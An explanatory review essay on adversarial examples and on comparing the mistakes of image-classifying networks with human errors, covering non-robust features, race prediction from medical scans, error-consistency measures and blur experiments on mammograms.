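In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the alterations use patterns that do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if that average stays positive even after the worst allowed alteration to every picture. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the worst alterations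 lower it by 0.8, to −0.3, the feature is useful but not robust, because it now points to the wrong class on average.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues created a training set in which only non-robust features pointed to the assigned labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each picture, they chose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, every dog becomes a frog).
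3. They altered the picture slightly so that the network assigned it to the new class.
4. They labelled the altered picture with that class. To a person, the result was a picture of a dog with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The table shows the new networks' accuracy on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

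| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The result for the fixed rule is lower but more striking, because a network that learned from what people see would have learned to call dogs frogs and got nearly every test picture wrong. The new network must have learned something else from the altered pictures that also helps it recognise real frogs.

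Buckner attributes to Wallace the objection that the first network had learned from correct labels and passed on some of its knowledge through the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues accept this description but reply that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge. Their reply is strongest when the labels follow the fixed rule, because the robust features then point to the wrong class. With random labels, a little information from robust features can leak into the alterations.

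A companion experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained to resist alterations to rebuild the pictures so that they mainly contained robust features. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures then showed considerable resistance too. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that the resistance depended heavily on the size of the alteration. With changes of up to 3 steps out of 255, the network got 42.2 percent of the pictures right. With changes of up to 8 steps, it got only 2.0 percent right, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly to resist alterations. Removing fragile features from a dataset is evidently harder than it first appeared.

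Predictive features do not explain every adversarial example either, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford and colleagues call the others *adversarial bugs*, flaws specific to one network. To find them, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. If an alteration fooled the original but hardly affected the copies, they counted it as a bug. By one of their cutoffs, bugs made up about 40 percent of successful alterations of up to 3 steps, but only 0.2 percent of those of up to 8 steps. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights cut the 40 percent figure to 16 percent, but it did not make the predictive features harder to manipulate.

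### Does prediction make the category correct?

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021), Buckner suggests that a network's answers to adversarial examples may not be mistakes at all, since people might ignore the features only because their perception is too weak. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. The invisible features predict the label.
2. A classifier's task is to predict the label.
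3. So a category that relies on these features is not mistaken, even where it differs from the human one.

The experiment with labels that look wrong to people supports the first step, but only for pictures from the same source as the training data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are entangled with visible ones from fragile features that are accidents of the dataset. The accidental ones, like the hospital markers on X-rays, may predict nothing in other data.

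Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether features are useful across different ways of learning. They trained networks on pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using one method that learned from labels and three that learned without them, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy achieved with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest share among the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

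That conclusion is a little too strong. A network that fills in missing parts of a picture loses almost nothing by ignoring a faint pattern, even if the pattern would help predict the label. Li and colleagues also extracted the features from networks trained on labels, which may have favoured training on labels in the comparison. Their result shows that the features are less generally useful than visible ones, but not that they fail to predict labels.

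The second step depends on what the classifier is for. In some sciences, the main goal is prediction, and a classifier need not match human perception. Buckner's example is protein folding, where AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. He speculates that such programs may use complicated patterns that people cannot grasp. A correct prediction of a protein's shape would not be a mistake just because it relied on such a pattern.

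A label on a photograph is different because it stands for a fact about what was in front of the camera. A sign classifier should identify the sign even when someone has put stickers on it. High average accuracy on ordinary pictures is evidence that it can do this, but ordinary pictures are only part of the task.

The conclusion also treats two claims as one, that a feature is worth using and that a particular answer is right. Suppose a faint texture accompanies frogs in 80 percent of ordinary pictures. The texture is good evidence of a frog, but a picture of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds the texture to it. A network that answers "frog" is wrong because the alteration has broken the connection that made the texture useful. So even if the first two steps are true, they don't make the network's answer to an adversarial example correct.

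The weight to give a disagreement between a person and a machine depends on whether something independent can settle it. People who look carefully at a figure in the road in daylight are almost never wrong about whether it is a person, so if a detector disagrees with them, the detector is probably wrong. Doctors are wrong about skin lesions much more often. If a network calls a lesion malignant and the doctor sees nothing suspicious, a biopsy can show that the network was right, even if nobody can see what it responded to.

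### Alien perception and lens flares

When no such check is available, it helps to know where a feature comes from. Buckner argues that it may be a real pattern in the world, random noise, or an *artefact*, which is a systematic pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. His examples include lens flares, the bright spots that appear in a photograph when strong light scatters inside the camera. Someone who doesn't understand lenses might mistake the spots for glowing objects in the sky, but someone who does can infer from them that there is a bright light nearby.

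The same artefact can be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots at the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without eliminating it. Buckner imagines approximating a heartbeat recording this way. The overshoot could help locate the beats, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

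Networks may instead detect real patterns that people can't. Buckner compares them to animals with four types of colour receptor, where people usually have three. Such an animal may see a striking patch in a bird's plumage that looks dull to people. It would be wrong to call this an error, because the patch is as real as any other colour.

Buckner recommends telling errors from knowledge by *triangulation*, which means analysing the same data with many different methods and trusting a pattern more if all of them find it. Li and colleagues' comparison was in effect a test of this kind, and the non-robust features did badly. Alterations do transfer between networks, which is evidence that the features are knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Networks trained in similar ways on similar data may share artefacts, just as two cameras with similar lenses produce similar flares.

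Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features therefore overlap, may explain how such artefacts arise. However, Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus about adversarial examples. Suppose the feature "whiskers" overlaps slightly with 80 others, and each of these, when weakly active, adds 0.015 to the signal for whiskers. One or two such contributions would make little difference, but an alteration that weakly activates all 80 adds 1.2, which could be as much as real whiskers would produce.

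In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network easier to fool, and that training a network to resist alterations reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a realistic image network, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition directly in such networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that correlations in the data influence which features overlap. This would explain why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses. If this account is right, the signal for whiskers is an artefact, even though the overlapping features may each correspond to something real.

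The HLRS blog post *The strangest error* objects that a theory of artefacts is impossible, because it would have to predict which patterns a network will wrongly extend to new cases, and that would require solving Goodman's riddle about "green" and "grue". This is a good reason to doubt that any theory will predict every artefact in advance, but engineers can explain particular artefacts without solving the riddle. For example, image generators used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced the patterns to one step of the process and reduced them by changing that step.

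### Are the features really invisible?

Adversarial alterations may have some effect on people too. Buckner describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) in which altered pictures misled people who had only limited time to look. For example, people often classified an altered picture of a cat as a dog. People can correct a first impression when they have unlimited time, so the result suggests that human and machine vision share some early steps, not that people are as easy to fool as networks.

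Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people pictures designed to fool networks, many of which looked like nonsense, and asked them to guess from a list which label a computer had assigned. According to Buckner, people guessed correctly well above chance. He suggests that the networks' labels may reflect what a picture resembles, while people also judge what it really shows. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. The networks were limited to a fixed list of labels, with no option for a picture that showed nothing in particular.

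Guessing a computer's answer is easier than making the same mistake yourself, and choosing from a short list makes it easier still. The experiment shows that some of the networks' odd answers make sense to people, but it provides little evidence about changes too small for people to notice.

### Recognising race in an X-ray

Race prediction from ordinary, unaltered medical images is the hardest case to classify simply as error or knowledge. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe that an X-ray does not reveal this. On chest X-rays from the same collections as their training images, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. The AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals,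 so quirks of a single hospital do not explain the result.

Gichoya and colleagues tested several other explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. A ninth of an X-ray was usually about as good as the whole, so the information was not confined to one part of the image. The networks could still predict race when a filter had removed so much of the image that radiologists could not tell it was an X-ray.

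The network they trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each group had an AUC of 0.75, which fits less well with their other results. This could mean that disease matters more than the other tests suggest, but balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

The feature is unusually predictive, but it is unclear what the networks have detected. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social and legal category, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. A network that predicts race must therefore be using physical or technical differences that correlate with it in the data.

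Later work has found possible confounders in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) used ultrasound videos of the heart from two medical centres. The networks predicted sex well but race much less well, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.71 on videos from the other centre. The researchers then varied how strongly race was linked to age or sex in the training data, for example by including mostly men among the White patients and mostly women among the others. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the mix, so a network can seem to recognise race when it is relying on age or sex. Age and sex do not explain the X-ray results, where they predicted race poorly, but an unmeasured difference could play the same role.

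*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks predicted race very accurately from magnetic resonance imaging scans of the heart, mostly using areas outside the heart. Accuracy remained high when the researchers removed the heart from the images. The areas used included fat under the skin and image artefacts, so a single prediction can combine real physical differences with flaws in the image. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

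Networks can learn to recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, as they can the hospital, but this does not show that a network trained to find pneumonia uses either. Gichoya and colleagues did not themselves measure differences in diagnosis between groups, but they cite earlier studies in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. If a model connects race with a diagnosis, a radiologist looking at the same X-ray cannot tell. Blurring or cropping the images would not reliably remove the information about race, so Gichoya and colleagues recommend recording race in medical datasets and checking each model's performance for every group.

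The networks have learned something true about the data, but a model can use it to make worse diagnoses. If sick Black patients were underdiagnosed in the past, a model that has learned this pattern will predict the old labels accurately and fail to diagnose similar patients.

### Mistakes no person would make

A network's mistakes may be harder to accept than a doctor's, even if it makes fewer of them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, call a mistake a *strange error* if it results from a change in the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find the mistake radically wrong. The panda labelled as a gibbon is one of their examples. Strange errors can also happen without anyone causing them on purpose. For example, researchers have collected ordinary photographs that they selected because networks badly misclassify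 them.

In medicine, Rathkopf and Heinrichs expect strange errors mainly from programs that choose among many diagnoses. They imagine a program that reports meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of some inscrutable pattern in the scan. They doubt that a program can make a radical mistake if it only decides whether one disease is present. Such a program can still surprise a doctor by missing an obvious case.

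Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that a program's greater reliability is not enough reason to believe it over a human expert. They imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and a program that gets 990 right, but the two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. They draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys about a man called Roger, who almost always recognises pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Such a mistake makes one wonder whether Roger ever knew what a cube was. People rarely need to ask what kind of mistakes a human expert makes, because they make similar ones themselves, but they cannot assume that a program's mistakes will be similar to their own.

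The example shows that an error count leaves out something important, but it doesn't show that the oncologist is the better choice. The oncologist makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 judgements and the program makes 10, so the program does more harm overall only if its average mistake is more than five times as harmful as the oncologist's. Strange errors might be that harmful in some settings, but someone would have to measure the harm, because a mistake can seem absurd without doing much damage.

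When a program and a person make mistakes equally often, which is better depends largely on who can catch the mistakes. Doctors know that subtle fractures are easy to miss, so they can order a second reading for unclear cases. A program that sometimes misses an obvious fracture undermines this precaution, because nobody orders a second reading of an easy case. Similarly, drivers expect other cars to slow down in fog, so they leave more room, but they can't prepare for a car that brakes on a clear road because of a pattern people can't see.

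However, a strange error is easier to recognise than a familiar one when someone checks the answer. A doctor who examines the patient may quickly reject an absurd diagnosis but accept a plausible wrong one. Strange errors are therefore worse mainly when nobody checks in time, as in a driverless car, or when the person checking cannot see the relevant facts.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a rule that would allow only models whose answers never differ from the truth by more than a set amount. Experts would measure the difference by judging how similar the model's answer is to the correct one. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite test can prove that a model will never exceed the limit, and that the rule could exclude an accurate model in favour of one that makes more mistakes, but of a familiar kind.

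Rathkopf and Heinrichs also argue that developers cannot be blamed for a particular strange error that nobody could have foreseen, so victims should be able to receive compensation without proving that someone was at fault. But developers know that strange errors occur, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs hold them responsible for taking this into account, testing thoroughly for ordinary errors, and not concealing the risk from patients.

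## Comparing the mistakes of people and machines

A person and a machine can make the same number of mistakes but on different cases. Suppose a radiologist and a program each read the same 100 scans and get 90 right. They may have misread the same ten scans, or they may have no mistakes in common, in which case they disagree about 20 scans.

Counting only how often a person and a machine agree is also misleading, because two readers who are each correct on 90 of 100 scans must agree on at least 80, even if they never misread the same scan.

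### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, called *error consistency*. It considers only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two readers' accuracies. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

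Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the observed agreement:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. κ is 1 if the readers are right and wrong on exactly the same scans, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

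For two readers with 90 percent accuracy, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

| Scans that both misread, out of 100 | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

An agreement of 84 percent sounds high, but it means that the readers share only two of their ten mistakes.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give κ a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They prove that when both readers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one reader would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the same agreement. We would expect a κ of 0.78 if the program copied 78 percent of the radiologist's answers.

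When two readers' accuracies, p₁ and p₂, differ, κ cannot reach 1, because the observed agreement is at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. If the radiologist is right 90 percent of the time and the program 70 percent, κ is at most 0.41, even if the program misreads every scan the radiologist misreads. If one of them is always right, κ is 0 however rarely the other is wrong. A low κ can therefore mean that two readers make different mistakes or merely that one makes many more.

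### Networks err like one another

Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 everyday categories, such as "dog" and "chair". The shape counted as the right answer. κ was 0.331 on average between two people, and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. CORnet-S was designed to resemble the primate visual system, but its κ was only 0.066 with people, compared with 0.711 with ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

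The κ values are low partly because people and the network differ so much in accuracy. People chose the shape about 78 percent of the time and ResNet-50 only 18 percent, so κ cannot exceed about 0.12. The network reached more than half of that maximum. The difference in accuracy is itself good evidence that the network handles these pictures differently from people, but κ adds little to that evidence.

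A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger comparison. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers to 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred or noisy photographs. The researchers tested 52 models on the same images and published everything as a benchmark called *model-vs-human*. The table shows four of the models.

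| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text from the web | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 43.4% | 0.165 |

κ between two people was roughly 0.45, judging by the gap that Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report for this benchmark in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, beat people by a wide margin, but its κ was hardly higher than AlexNet's. This may again partly reflect unequal accuracy, this time because the model was better than people.

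On 12 of the 17 sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes. On the other five, where people were more accurate than the models, a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues saw this as partial success, but it may be less impressive than it looks, because the maximum possible κ also rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people.

The benchmark results also suggest why networks make similar mistakes. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were trained on the same photographs, had a κ of 0.68. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, had a κ of only 0.10. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes, where κ was 0.71 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that networks trained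 on similar data find the same shortcuts. If so, developers who want several networks to check one another should vary the training data and not only the design.

### How many pictures a comparison needs

Accurate readers make few mistakes, so κ depends on a small number of cases. If two readers each get 90 percent of 160 pictures right, each makes 16 mistakes, and having one more mistake in common raises κ by 0.07. That is as large as the difference between CLIP and ResNet-50 in the benchmark, though the benchmark averages over many such sets of pictures.

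Klein and colleagues measured this uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. They repeatedly drew random samples from the recorded answers, allowing the same answer to appear more than once, and recalculated κ each time. The range containing the middle 95 percent of the results is a confidence interval. In simulations with 400 pictures and a true κ of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the benchmark.

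The gap remained when averaged over the whole benchmark, and Klein and colleagues consider it probably real. The ranking of models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking that uses some of the same human data and measures how closely networks resemble the brain. CLIP came first there, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

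The rough order of the models was more stable. Rankings based on the resampled answers had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original ranking, so the benchmark can probably separate models near the top from those near the bottom. For future experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per participant or model and an accuracy of around 75 percent, which leaves enough mistakes to compare.

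### What people see in a fifth of a second

Some of the gap may come from the viewing conditions. People in the benchmark saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that interrupted further processing. In that time, human vision picks up coarse shapes better than fine detail, while a network receives every pixel.

Wolff and colleagues tested how much this matters by blurring the pictures before giving them to a large version of CLIP, without retraining it. They compared its answers with those of people who had seen the unblurred pictures. κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which they describe as halving the gap to the human level. Too much blur lowered κ again.

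The result also undermines the suggestion that learning to generate images makes a model see more like a person. Researchers had offered this explanation for the previous record κ of 0.31, set by Imagen, a model built to generate images. But Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, and when Wolff and colleagues did the same for CLIP, its κ reached 0.35.

Blurring could have helped because it removes details that people had no time to see, and it may also have brought the model's accuracy closer to theirs. Wolff and colleagues note that a model has to be about as accurate as people to get the highest possible κ, so making a model better than people at recognising altered images can lower its score for human-like mistakes.

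### Giving the same wrong answer

Error consistency does not take into account what the wrong answers were. Two programs may both fail to recognise a bear, but one calls it a cat and the other a book. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and compares the problem to a multiple-choice exam. If two students get the same question wrong, it may just be a hard question, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they probably share a misunderstanding.

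They therefore propose *misclassification agreement*, which covers only the items that both deciders get wrong. It uses the same formula as error consistency, but "observed" is now the share of these items on which both give the same wrong answer. The expected share depends on how often each decider uses each label. Suppose a person and a program misclassify the same 40 pictures, and each labels 50 percent of them "cat", 30 percent "dog" and 20 percent "book". By chance, they would give the same answer on 38 percent of the pictures (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38). If they do so on 28 of the 40, or 70 percent, misclassification agreement is (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.52.

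The two measures can differ widely. When experimenters strongly reduced the contrast of pictures, people largely misidentified the same ones but gave different wrong answers. Error consistency was therefore high and misclassification agreement low.

Misclassification agreement needs even more data, because it uses only the items that both deciders get wrong. Two readers who are 90 percent accurate with a κ of 0.11 are both wrong on only about 20 of every 1,000 scans. The measure is also uninformative when there are only two classes. If a doctor and a program are both wrong about whether a lesion is malignant or benign, they must have given the same answer.

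### Comparing at equal difficulty

The model-vs-human benchmark averages over very different conditions. A slightly grey photograph and one that people can barely recognise both count as altered, and there is no obvious way to equate an amount of blur with an amount of noise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) solve this by measuring every alteration by its effect on people.

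To measure how hard altered pictures are for people, they first convert people's accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100 percent. An accuracy of 90 percent becomes 2.2 and one of 50 percent becomes 0. They then subtract the average for unaltered pictures from the average for altered ones, and divide by the standard deviation for unaltered pictures. By this measure, a filter that blurs pictures and one that leaves only fine edges make them about equally hard at certain settings, although the results look very different.

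Xu and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the conditions into four groups, which amount to almost no, mild, strong and extreme distortion. People did no better than chance in the extreme group, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with models. For the mild and strong groups, they averaged each model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A model with a ratio of 1 would resemble people as closely as people resemble one another.

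They tested 31 models of three kinds: convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate), and vision-language models such as CLIP (which learn from pictures together with text). Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers. Under strong distortion, vision transformers caught up with vision-language models, and both made more human-like mistakes than convolutional networks. (The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its abstract and detailed results agree on the order given here.) Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like, but no model came close to the human level.

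Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely on fine texture, which survives mild distortion but not strong distortion. They also suggest that language helps vision-language models confuse the same things people do. Their comparison can't show that language is the cause, because these models also learned from different and generally much larger collections of pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had found that more training data often makes mistakes more human-like.

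### Newer models reach the human level on one test

Most of the models in that comparison are several years old. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including 23 recent commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes for which ten people's answers were already public. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four of those also matched the average κ between two people. All four were commercial, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The median κ of the other 30 was 78 percent of the human level.

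So at least some models can make human-like mistakes on one kind of picture while being more accurate than people. But 80 pictures are far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so it is uncertain which models really reached the human level. That level is an average over pairs drawn from only ten people.

The human-like mistakes didn't extend to every task. Athreya and Malladi also had models pick the odd one out among colours and among objects. The models that agreed most with people on one task often showed only ordinary agreement on another.

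Another recent benchmark, *LAION-C* (2025), reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on newer kinds of distortion, and concludes that the differences are still quite large. However, each participant saw a different set of pictures, so each picture has only one human answer, and agreement between people can't be calculated. A κ of 0.45 is low compared with the theoretical maximum of 1, but it would be close to the level of agreement between people in the older benchmark.

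### Shared mistakes can have different causes

Even a κ of 1 would not prove that a person and a machine have the same concept. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list that always produce the same result through different steps. Similarly, a radiologist may miss a faint fracture because it is hard to see, while a program misses it because the X-ray did not come from the portable scanner, which the program associates with fractures. If faint fractures are usually X-rayed on another scanner, the radiologist and the program will share many mistakes, but they would stop doing so at a hospital that uses its scanners differently.

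Geirhos and colleagues consider a κ of 0 more conclusive, since they take it to mean that two deciders use different strategies. But suppose two doctors apply exactly the same criteria and make mistakes only when they are briefly distracted. Their mistakes fall on unrelated scans, so κ is about 0. A low κ is therefore evidence of different strategies only if the mistakes are systematic. Researchers could check this by showing the same people the same pictures twice and measuring how consistent each person's answers are.

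### From everyday objects to roads and scans

The 16 categories in the benchmark include bicycles, cars and trucks, but not people. Each picture has one right answer, and the participants know that one of the 16 must apply. A driver has to notice a pedestrian nobody has pointed out, and usually sees the scene change over several seconds. A radiologist has years of training and can study a scan for much longer than 200 milliseconds. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about either job, but they show that a highly accurate machine can still make mistakes unlike a person's.

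Error consistency is also hard to apply to detectors because a detector can report a pedestrian at any place in an image, so there is no natural list of places where it was right not to report one. Including more empty places raises both the accuracy and the expected agreement. Researchers could compare people and detectors only on pedestrians who are really there, but this would leave out false alarms.

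The comparison is easier with scans, because each patient either has the disease or does not. Researchers could have radiologists and a program read the same 1,000 scans, then check their answers against an independent test such as a biopsy. The scans would need to include enough difficult cases for both to make mistakes. The program could still be useful if κ were low, because readers who make different mistakes can catch each other's.

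A high κ would not show that the program is safe either, because κ gives every mistake the same weight. A program that shares eight of a radiologist's ten mistakes has a κ of 0.78, but its other two mistakes could be failures to spot large tumours that no radiologist would miss.

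## Comparing the features and similarities that people and machines use

Even a high error consistency does not show what a radiologist or a program relied on. Researchers can learn more by changing one property of an image, such as its sharpness, and seeing whose answers change. They can also compare which images people and networks treat as similar.

### Blurring mammograms

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms (X-rays of the breast), which removes fine detail but leaves larger shapes. If blurring changes a network's answers but not a radiologist's, the network probably depends on fine detail that the radiologist ignores.

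The researchers analysed two kinds of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are less localised, so radiologists have to consider a larger part of the image.

Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Each exam came in nine levels of blur, from none to a filter that strongly weakened any detail smaller than a few millimetres. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random level, because a first reading could have influenced a second. Five networks with the same design but different random starting weights judged every exam at all nine levels.

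Each radiologist's answers therefore covered only a ninth of the combinations of exam and blur. To fill the gaps, Makino and colleagues fitted a statistical model, in which the probability that a reader calls a breast malignant is:

P(malignant) = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term b depends on the kind of lesion, μ on the particular breast, and ν on the reader's own tendencies with that kind of lesion. The term γ is the effect of the blur, and it has a separate value for each combination of blur level and kind of lesion. If γ is −1, for example, the blur divides the odds of a "malignant" answer by about 2.7.

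A negative γ means that readers report cancer less readily, whether or not they are right. The researchers therefore also used the model to simulate a full set of answers and measured how well these answers separated malignant breasts from others.

| | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp images | Networks trained on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | Less confident, worse separation | Less confident, worse separation | Slightly smaller decline |
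| Soft tissue lesions | Almost no effect | Less confident, worse separation | Smaller loss of confidence, separation unaffected |

Makino and colleagues conclude that radiologists and networks use different features to detect soft tissue lesions. The result for microcalcifications is inconclusive. Blurring the images hurt the performance of both radiologists and networks, which suggests that both need fine detail, but they may still use it differently.

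When the researchers pooled the two kinds of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur. Suppose, as a simplified example, that blurring lowers radiologists' accuracy by 20 points on microcalcifications and not at all on soft tissue lesions, while it lowers networks' accuracy by 10 points on each. If the two kinds are equally common, both groups lose 10 points on average. An average can hide a difference between people and machines, just as it can hide a network's weakness on one group of patients.

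Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts had cancer, and about 30 of those had soft tissue lesions. The ten radiologists together made about 33 readings of these breasts at each of the nine levels of blur, so the study could have missed a modest effect of blur on those readings.

### Detail that the networks did not need

The networks in the main comparison had never seen a blurred mammogram, so the blur was a distribution shift as well as a loss of information. To separate the two effects, Makino and colleagues trained new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. These networks distinguished malignant from other soft tissue cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. The blurred images therefore still contained enough information for this task, and the original networks had failed mainly because the blur was unfamiliar. Training on blurred images helped much less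 with microcalcifications, which consist of fine detail.

This weakens the conclusion about soft tissue lesions a little. The original networks may have used fine detail as evidence of cancer, or they may have responded badly to images unlike their training data. Radiologists had an advantage because they have probably seen the blur caused when patients move during a mammogram. In either case, a change that hardly matters to a radiologist can make a network miss a tumour. A hospital can reduce this risk by including blurred images in training.

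Another experiment tested where in the image fine detail mattered. Seven radiologists looked at 120 of the exams and drew up to three boxes around the most suspicious areas of each image. The researchers blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside hurt the networks about as much as blurring everything, while blurring the inside had much less effect. The networks trained on sharp images were evidently sensitive to detail in places that the radiologists did not find suspicious.

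That detail could be a shortcut or a real sign of disease in the surrounding tissue, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The area outside the boxes is also much larger, so blurring it makes the image look less familiar overall.

### Images that only a network recognises

Blurring tests one property that the researchers chose in advance. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a more open-ended method in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour vision research, *metamers* are lights that differ physically but look identical. A *model metamer* is an image that differs from a photograph but produces almost the same activity inside a network.

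To make one from a photograph of a dog, for example, the researchers recorded the activity the photograph produced at a chosen stage of the network. They then started with random noise and, keeping the network's weights fixed, repeatedly changed the pixels by gradient descent to bring the activity they produced closer to the recorded activity. The researchers kept the result only if the two activities matched far better than those of two random images, and the network gave it the same class as the photograph.

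Metamers are the reverse of adversarial examples, because the network's answer stays the same while people may see something else. A network that resists adversarial examples can therefore still classify many images as dogs when no person would.

Feather and colleagues showed metamers from ten vision models to groups of about 20 people, who chose among 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people could recognise them. Metamers from the last stages often looked like noise, and people recognised them hardly more often than the roughly 6 percent expected from guessing. This happened even with models then near the top of Brain-Score, a ranking of models by their similarity to the brain. The results were similar for models trained without labels and for models that recognise spoken words.

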